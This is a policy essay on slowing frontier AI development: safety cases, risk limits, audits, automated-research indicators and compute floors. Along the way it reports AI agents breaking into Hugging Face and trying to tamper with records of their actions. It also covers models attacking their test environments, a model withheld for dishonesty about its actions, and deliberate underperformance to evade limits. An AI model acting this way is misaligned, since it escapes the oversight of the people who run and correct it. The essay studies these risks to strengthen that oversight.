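OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

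After a test found a dangerous capability in Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and added protections. These included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*. OpenAI judged the protections sufficient and released Astra in early September, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. This is roughly what a conditional pause should achieve, on a small scale.

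However, OpenAI itself had defined the threshold, run the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. The models were also becoming too capable for some of the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score may show that a model has passed a threshold, but not how far past it is. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the problems before, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

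### Proving safety before continuing

With a threshold, development continues until a test finds danger. A *safety case* reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to argue first, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the long use of safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for decisions about developing AI as well as deploying it.

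Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry show how such an argument might develop. Suppose a company has to show that its AI systems won't sabotage their successors. At first it may be enough to show that they can't. Once that is no longer clear, the company has to combine other evidence, such as restrictions on what the systems can access, human review of their code, monitoring that would catch sabotage, and signs that the systems don't tend to deceive. Anthropic doesn't commit to following all of its recommendations if other companies don't.

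OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems acquire complicated new behaviour at each level of capability and the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match.

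*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese financial press, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving and pausing training runs. After a team has written its safety case, another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk independently. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that might invalidate the case, the company has to pause every affected run.

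This design is stronger than a list of thresholds because a lack of proof that a run is dangerous isn't enough to let it continue. The people with a veto still work for OpenAI, though auditors would get enough access to check the case. By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It then proposed shared thresholds for all frontier developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal didn't specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

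### A legal limit on risk per month

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would take these judgements away from the companies. Its *How to pace the US frontier* includes simpler rules on how companies use compute and how recent a model they may use for research, but the group's ideal is a legal limit on risk itself. It would work like this:

1. The government appoints several outside assessors and gives them the same access to each company as an employee.
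2. Each assessor estimates how likely the company's planned work over a coming period is to cause an irreversible AI takeover.
3. The government takes a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company.
4. A company whose estimate is above the limit has to change its plans until the estimate falls.

To stay under a risk limit, the company could slow down, but it could also withdraw a model that had misbehaved, pay for better monitoring or choose a less efficient design that people could understand more easily. A limit on capability gives it much less reason to take these other steps. The AI Futures Project also expects a risk limit to slow companies most in the late stages of a takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can help most with safety research.

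The group gives an example of a takeoff, stressing that its numbers are uncertain. The takeoff begins with the *Automated Coder*, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, it takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible takeover. The rule might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group calculates that, with three frontier companies, each could take on an average risk of about 1% a month.

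Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1% chance of takeover, the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.99^54, or about 58%. The total risk is therefore

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

At full speed, a total of 75% works out to about 2.5% per company per month, so the limit would cut the monthly risk by about 60%. This assumes the companies fail independently. If the three used such similar methods that they would always fail together, the total would be only about 17%.

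However, 18 months is how long the takeoff would last without the rule, and a rule that slows companies makes it longer. Each extra month adds three company-months of risk.

| Length of takeoff | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly limit that would keep the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 24 months | 52% | 0.71% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 36 months | 66% | 0.47% |
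| 46 months | 75% | 0.37% |

The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, extending 18 months to 30. If the companies stayed at the limit throughout, the total risk would be about 60%. To bring it down to the group's 40%, the limit would have to be cut nearly in half.

A company might even meet a monthly limit just by slowing down. Suppose the risk from each step up in capability doesn't depend on how long the step takes. Spreading the same steps over 46 months would cut each company's monthly risk from 2.5% to 1%, which is within the limit, but the total risk would still be 75%. Extra time lowers the total only if companies use it to make each step safer. A government could instead set a risk budget for the whole takeoff and deduct each month's risk from it, but it would have to guess how many months the budget must cover.

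### Where the rule could fail

**A system might pass the threshold between tests.** OpenAI's original framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, according to the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully within a fivefold increase, so a threefold increase could conceivably change how dangerous a model is.

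Anthropic had also planned a sixfold buffer between its models and the danger point. In 2024 it dropped this requirement, reporting that its methods couldn't give confident predictions about such a buffer. It also extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

A takeoff would make these gaps much worse. In the worked example of an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, a sixfold buffer would last more than nine months at the start, but only about four weeks once progress was ten times faster. At that speed, a six-month interval between tests would allow at least as much progress as five years at the starting pace. The margin for error therefore has to allow for the time people need to respond, and grow as progress accelerates.

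Developers can partly replace occasional tests with constant monitoring. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that now check models as they generate text during riskier work. If staff can't rule out a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. It can catch bad behaviour quickly, but it can't reveal a capability that a model hasn't used yet. Tests before release have gaps too. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure during internal use that its existing tests had missed.

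**Companies might hide what their models can do.** A company could stay below a limit by training its model to underperform on research tasks. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect this. The inspectors could train the model further on research tasks to bring out its real ability, and use AI auditors to search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to fail.

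To resume, a company needs trustworthy evidence about how a model will behave, which is harder to get. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of runs. Astra never did, but a model that recognised the trap would also have scored zero. Such tests can still affect a release. OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more inclined to exceed its instructions, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026).

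**The assessors' risk estimates would be subjective.** If they put the risk at 1% per company per month when it was really 2%, the total over 54 company-months would be 66%, not 42%. Experience would correct the estimates only slowly. With three companies, the chance of getting through a year without a takeover is 70% if the true figure is 1% and 48% if it is 2%, so a year without one would be weak evidence that the assessors were right. Averaging several estimates would reduce individual errors but not a bias that all the assessors share.

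They would also need to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project suggests that an early sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, would be a more useful marker than a billion deaths, but it admits that early signs are vague and harder to agree on. METR already reviews risks at several frontier companies but does not quantify them. Assessors may be better at judging which of two plans is riskier than at telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk. If so, their work would still be valuable, but nobody should rely on the 40% figure.

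Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers. The AI Futures Project accepts that an institution that can resist this pressure is hard to build, and that a bad version could displace rules that are harder to game. A hostile government could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute limit that applied equally to everyone. Strict rules on independence would help. Anthropic, for instance, requires that its outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company and don't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. But it commits to outside review only if it has a highly capable model and has removed important information from the public report, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

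**Rivals might not stop.** An American law would solve Anthropic's problem within the United States by binding every American company at once, but foreign companies could continue. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods.

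This limited lead explains why the group's example allows so much risk. The government would set the limit at the level of risk that the United States could achieve alone, tighten it if China introduced similar rules and relax it if China sped up. The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high". By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Supporters of a halt can fairly object that a law permitting a 40% chance of permanently losing control is hardly a safety standard, even if the alternative is 75%. If the limit were close to aviation's, probably no company could meet it today, and the conditional pause would become a halt.

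## Building the power to see and to act before it is needed

To enforce a limit on risk, a government needs assessors with access to AI companies, evidence they can trust, and an official with the power to make a company change its plans. Governments have little of this today, and a fast takeoff would leave almost no time to create it. One proposal is therefore for governments to acquire information, staff and legal authority now, and decide later whether to restrict AI development. People usually treat these as one decision.

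### The case for deciding later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, named this strategy and set it out in detail. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They start from four assumptions:

1. *Transformative AI*, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
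3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

In an earlier preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. The published essay omits it, so people who expect the opposite can also accept the case for building capacity. But the essay's case for holding back on regulation still relies partly on a similar idea, the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

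The alternatives to this strategy include leaving AI to the market and regulating it strictly now. Winter and Bullock oppose leaving it to the market, arguing that even committed libertarians don't want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will step in, and an unprepared government would probably do it badly. Winter and Bullock also oppose strict rules now, arguing that governments are poor at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once.

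The strategy is "radical" because its proponents want governments to commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth taking. This is persuasive about money, since testing laboratories and salaries are cheap compared with the stakes. It's less persuasive about political capital, because when a legislature passes few laws on AI, a useless one may displace a better one.

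### What governments would build

A government first needs information. It can make companies publish facts about their models, which academics and campaigners can then examine, or report to an agency in confidence, which allows for more sensitive detail. The United States nearly adopted a confidential reporting rule. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that frontier developers report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would have had to send an email every few months. The companies suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

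Audits would come next, to check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them. Winter and Bullock also want employees to be able to report serious dangers to a designated federal agency without losing their jobs, even if nobody has broken a law. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws. A company that released a similar model to the public without warning would probably not be breaking any law.

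Information is of little use to an agency that can't interpret it. Winter and Bullock consider hiring most important, and want governments to employ more experts than they currently need so that they have enough in an emergency. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of outside experts whom the government could call in, since private companies can pay many times a government salary. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Winter and Bullock would write the American centre into law, with a larger budget and a broader mandate to test models. They would also set up secure channels between agencies and between allied governments, because nobody could build these during an emergency.

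Rules should be easy to change. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, an agency could have adjusted the threshold fairly quickly, whereas the legislature would have had to pass a new law. Winter and Bullock also recommend conditional rules. A legally required conditional pause would be one example.

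Two further measures would stop governments from losing options they already have. One is better security at AI companies, since a government can't control how a foreign state uses a model it has stolen. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary standards, which the US government could make a condition of its grants and contracts. The other is to keep state AI laws in place until there is a federal law to replace them. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that, in its original form, would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

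### Measuring automated research

A government wouldn't be able to tell from general information about AI models whether an intelligence explosion was beginning, because companies use their research systems internally first. Chan, Winter and their colleagues want companies to report standard indicators of automation to governments and outside auditors. The indicators would help answer three questions.

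The first question is whether an explosion is likely. Companies would report how they divide research spending among human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. These figures would replace rough guesses like the one Whitfill and Wu had to make about research compute. Reports on how long training runs take and which tasks still need people would help test the other possible brakes on progress.

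To find out whether an intelligence explosion has begun, officials would look at the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of algorithmic improvement. Companies would also help officials judge whether people still control the process by reporting how they decide to expand internal use of AI, where AI influences important research decisions, how they supervise the AI, and what goes wrong.

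*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures in all. It singles out the first four in this table as promising candidates for confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

| Indicator | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run | Whether people still direct the research | Staff may understate how much they relied on AI |
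| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Whether the systems need closer supervision | A successful attempt may go unnoticed |
| How the company divides its computing power | Whether AI agents inside the company are doing more of the work | Market demand and efficiency gains also change the division |
| Compute costs as a share of all research spending | Whether machines are replacing paid researchers | Larger training runs and dearer chips raise the share too |
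| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | How fast AI is becoming more efficient | It doesn't measure the best score anyone can reach |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to checking AI's work | Company priorities may have changed |
| Defects in AI-written code and analysis | Whether human review is keeping up | Companies may define defects differently |

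The indicators are more informative together. A company that devotes more computing power to its own AI agents may simply be growing, but automation is a more likely explanation if that use grows much faster than use by customers. A rise in defects would be more concerning if AI was also making more of the important decisions. Companies could also compare how much AI speeds up safety teams with how much it speeds up other teams, to see whether automation is helping safety research keep pace.

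Most of these indicators record automation that has already happened, so they give limited warning. They also come mainly from the companies, and a company that feared government intervention could understate its figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the results or collect some of the data themselves.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test a system before its developer uses it internally. A test just before public release could come too late, after the system had already spent months helping to build its successor. Internal systems can also cause harm outside the company. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had given about 1,200 internal agents separate hacking tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face and tried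 to tamper with the records of their actions. Because this happened during an evaluation, Chan and colleagues also propose running some tests on networks with no outside connection.

An auditor can examine how a whole company behaves, whereas a test covers one system at one moment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors interview staff and have access to the models' internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and internal decisions. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to head policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

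The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, which Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes as some outside testing with limited access. The second gives auditors more confidential information and lets them rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An audit today could therefore catch careless mistakes and some false claims, but it might miss an intelligence explosion that a company was determined to conceal.

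Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. Auditors would monitor fast-changing systems continuously and return after serious incidents or major releases.

Embedded auditors would go further by working inside the company. Chan and colleagues point to the American examples of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose examiners supervise national banks. An on-site inspector can notice changes as they happen, attend meetings and question staff without waiting for a written report.

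The comparison is imperfect because nuclear and bank inspectors check companies against detailed rules, and their agencies can impose penalties. AI has few agreed standards, so an embedded auditor might see that a company had handed most of its research to AI but have no rule for judging whether this was unsafe. A private auditor also couldn't order the company to stop. The arrangement would give a government early knowledge, but the government would still need a law that allowed it to act.

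### What existing law covers

Current law focuses on what companies publish. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risk. Large developers must also describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using AI in their own work (*internal deployment*), including the risk that a model will evade oversight. But the law largely leaves the choice of safeguards to the company and doesn't specify indicators of automation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on publication.

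The EU requires more detail. Its AI Act works largely through a Code of Practice, under which companies write a general safety framework and a separate report on each model, and sometimes must send these to the European AI Office. However, the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and it's often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. This would matter more during an intelligence explosion, when a company might modify its internal models continually. Fortune reports that some people think the Act implies a need for independent auditors. One of the provisions they cite requires outside assessments of AI in sensitive uses such as lending and medical care, but that provision wouldn't cover a company's own research.

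Protection for whistleblowers has similar gaps. SB 53's special protections apply only to employees whose jobs involve catastrophic risk. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but it generally doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no EU law. In the United States, a bipartisan bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety or national security.

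President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it has no legal force. Chan and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure.

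### Brakes built in advance

A government that saw an intelligence explosion beginning might want to interrupt it without shutting down everything else on the same computers. Chan and colleagues propose that governments, data-centre operators and AI companies prepare procedures for pausing particular research workloads. Officials would need legal power and a contact at each data centre, and operators would need a way to tell automated research from other work. For reporting purposes, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that labels each job submitted to a company's machines, and the labels could also identify which jobs to pause. Regular drills would show whether the procedure worked and whether a company could resume afterwards without losing much.

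In a January 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a much blunter measure that would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, so any one of them could stop the hardware by withholding its signature.

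At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, better software would make up for even a 90% cut in computing power in a little over two years, though a shortage of chips would probably slow that pace. The larger problem is that the mechanism has to be inside the hardware before the emergency. If it were added only to new machines, older ones would keep running without it, and manufacturers would need years to replace them.

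Winter and Bullock do not recommend broader emergency powers because they fear that a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, officials appeared to be punishing the company for lawful positions it had taken in a contract negotiation, by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to take similar action, such as forcing a company to change a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock's measures would therefore do much more to help governments see a takeoff than to stop one.

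### Would governments use the power, and use it well?

Capacity helps only if governments decide to use it. Winter and Bullock want governments to act once a risk is clearly intolerable, but they don't say what evidence would show that. A reader commenting on Bullock's shorter version of the argument (2026) calls this the harder problem. Supporters can reply that a rule written today might use the wrong measurements, as SB 1047's cost threshold did, and that better information would lead to better rules.

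That reply is strong if progress stays gradual but much weaker in a fast takeoff, because deciding later would often mean asking a legislature to act within months. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this to argue against cancelling state laws too early, but it is also a reason not to leave the main decision to Congress in an emergency. Under their conditional rules, Congress could settle in advance who decides, which indicators require that person to decide, and how long an order lasts without congressional approval. An agency could set the thresholds and update them.

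Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. An official who can pause individual workloads could do this by choosing whose workloads to pause. Buterin's signatures would apply to all the machines at once, so no government could quietly exempt a favoured company, but stopping nearly everyone's AI would be so disruptive that the signatories might hesitate until it was too late. A government that wanted the power to pause individual workloads could tie it to triggers that applied equally to every company and let courts review each order quickly. Winter and Bullock would also limit governments to AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Bullock admits that he can't rule out abuse of the new powers.

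The burden of reporting seems easier to manage. Some indicators would take little work to report, since companies already track their spending on compute and staff. Others, such as labelling AI-written code and following up every defect, would take much more. A government could begin with the easier ones and require the full set only from the few companies at the frontier. Companies may worry more about secrecy than paperwork, because figures on how they use their computing power could reveal their research strategy to competitors. The government would have to protect the data well, which is another reason to gain experience with less sensitive reports first.

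Close contact with companies could also compromise the inspectors, who would depend on the companies for information and perhaps for their next job. Private auditors might also depend on the companies for income. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want a separate body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. These measures would not protect a regulator from political pressure. Another reader of Bullock's article argues that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, which ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, makes it much harder to build an expert staff at the agency.

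Supporters of a halt worry instead that governments could spend years preparing while companies continue towards the point of no return. Winter and Bullock answer that people who want stricter rules should still support their measures, since those measures have a better chance of becoming law soon and don't stop anyone from campaigning for more. They are right about the measures themselves, since a halt would need most of them too. But radical optionality also advises governments not to regulate heavily in the meantime, and the argument for building capacity doesn't justify that advice. Someone who thinks the danger is close could accept every measure in the essay and still want binding limits on development while governments put those measures in place.

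## Slowing development without stopping it

*Pacing* means setting binding limits that let companies keep improving their AI systems, but more slowly, so that safety researchers, auditors and legislators have more time to work as the systems become dangerous.

A short pause may not add useful time to prepare. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that preparation is most valuable in a *critical window*, when AI systems are similar enough to dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them but aren't yet dangerous themselves. A six-month pause that ends before this window opens only delays it. The pause may also shorten the window, because chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime and companies can then use all the improvements at once (the overhang). A slowdown throughout the window makes it longer. felipecalerof accepts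 that a full pause could be better if dangerous capabilities appear suddenly, or if preparation takes more time than any slowdown could provide.

### How pacing reached the political agenda

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers warned that automated research could speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

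OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one count, the signers included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signers asked only for the ability to slow development, so people who disagreed about whether to use it could still sign. One OpenAI signer, Leo Gao, wrote that companies had to coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive, while another opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want to be able to slow down, but weak evidence that they want to do so now. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it too soft, and objected that security measures would be useless once AI systems began improving themselves in earnest.

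The US government had already slowed some releases that summer. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company can still use an unreleased model to automate its own research.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce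 the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment.

His plan starts with evaluators inside every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Competitors who agree to limit their progress might break antitrust law, so Amodei also asks for a waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

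Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about an intelligence explosion, which depends on how companies use their systems internally. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

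Karpf (2026) questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei (2026) later outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that would include a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

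Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). One company's delay does little to slow frontier development if its competitors continue.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

About a week after the open letter, the AI Futures Project proposed several rules the US government could impose on its own companies. The group had drafted them in about a week and called them tentative. It considers one of them, a monthly risk limit, the best but the hardest to run well, so it also proposes rules based on things easier to measure.

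One of these is a *compute floor*, which reserves most of a company's computing power for purposes other than making AI more capable. The group suggests these shares:

- at least 70% for running existing models for outside customers;
- at least 25% for safety research that the company publishes, or for outside safety nonprofits;
- the remaining 5% for work on capabilities, including training, experiments and running AI researchers.

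Companies could keep earning money from their existing models, and the government could adjust the customer share as conditions changed. A share of 100% would effectively pause frontier training. The group suggests this as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

A compute floor should slow automated research whichever side is right about compute bottlenecks. Automated researchers and their experiments run on the same chips, so a company with fewer chips for research can run fewer of both.

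Embedded auditors would check the shares by examining how the company used its chips and confirming that supposed customer requests really came from outside. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower protections and interviews might be enough if the penalties were harsh. felipecalerof suggests subtracting customer use from the company's total compute as a rough cross-check. That wouldn't catch a company that labelled its research as customer use, so auditors would still need to see the work itself. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

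It is harder to check what research is for, because much of it improves both safety and capabilities, and a company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check whether the company had published the research, so they wouldn't have to decide which kind it was. A company would have little reason to use computing power reserved for safety research to improve its models, because it would pay for all of that computing power but share the benefits with every competitor.

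Publication could also make the safety research less useful. A company won't want to use its best code in an experiment if it then has to reveal that code. The AI Futures Project suggests this procedure:

1. Start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities.
2. Require companies to publish all results and code, with exceptions approved in advance for details such as a model's architecture.
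3. Let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities becomes public.
4. Adjust the rules until they produce useful safety research without much progress on capabilities, then raise the floor to about 25%.

Some safety research would still make models more capable. The group assumes that this leakage is worth another 5% of the company's compute, or one fifth of the safety share, which doubles the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%. If two fifths leaked, the effective share would be 15%. Publication could increase leakage, because each company could also learn from its competitors' research. Nobody has measured the leakage, so the government would have to learn from the trial how strict the rule was.

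The AI Futures Project ran its forecasting model with these numbers, using the median estimates of two of its members and starting the floors at the Automated Coder milestone. It judges that fixed shares add most of their extra time at relatively low capability levels, before the late stages when time would be most valuable.

In the worked example of an intelligence explosion, this happens because the early doublings take much longer than the later ones. If a compute floor made every doubling take twice as long, it would add about 10.5 months to the first three doublings, but only about two months to the seventh, eighth and ninth combined. A floor set as a fixed share of compute also leaves r, the returns to research effort, unchanged, so if r is above 1, the floor delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

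Companies also keep adding chips. A company with ten times as many chips as before can do as much research with 10% of them as it could previously do with all of them. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares using regular measurements of each company's best models, including unreleased ones. felipecalerof proposes an absolute cap on how much compute each company may use for research in a year. A rising tax would apply below the cap, and a separate limit would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one training run. Companies could earn a higher research cap with an approved safety case.

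The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect large companies from new competitors. A customer floor could have this effect, because a company with millions of customers could easily use 70% of its compute to serve them, while a start-up that hadn't released a product couldn't. The government could exempt small companies, which could then catch up with the leaders. That would weaken a cartel, but felipecalerof warns that more companies near the frontier would make some risks worse.

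### Allowing only older models to do AI research

Another AI Futures Project proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train and sell newer models. The group recommends either this rule or the full set of compute floors, although the government could combine the rule with the safety floor.

Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it.

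How much such a rule slows research depends on how quickly models are improving. The table shows how far the newest models would get ahead of those allowed to do research if software quality doubled every 4.5 months, the starting pace in the worked example.

| Waiting period | Gap at the starting pace | Gap if progress were ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.1 doublings | 1 doubling |
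| 60 to 90 days | 0.4 to 0.7 doublings | 4 to 7 doublings |
| 9 months | 2 doublings | 20 doublings |

If progress stays at the starting pace, a nine-month wait sets a company back two doublings, which isn't trivial. In December 2026, engineers would have to go back to models that had finished training by March, such as Claude Opus 4.6. But if AI isn't accelerating research much, using an older model won't slow a company much, so someone who doubts that a fast takeoff is coming should expect the rule to be a small burden.

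In an intelligence explosion, the newest models would be vastly better than the ones the rule allowed. The gap probably wouldn't reach 20 doublings in practice, because older models couldn't drive progress that quickly.

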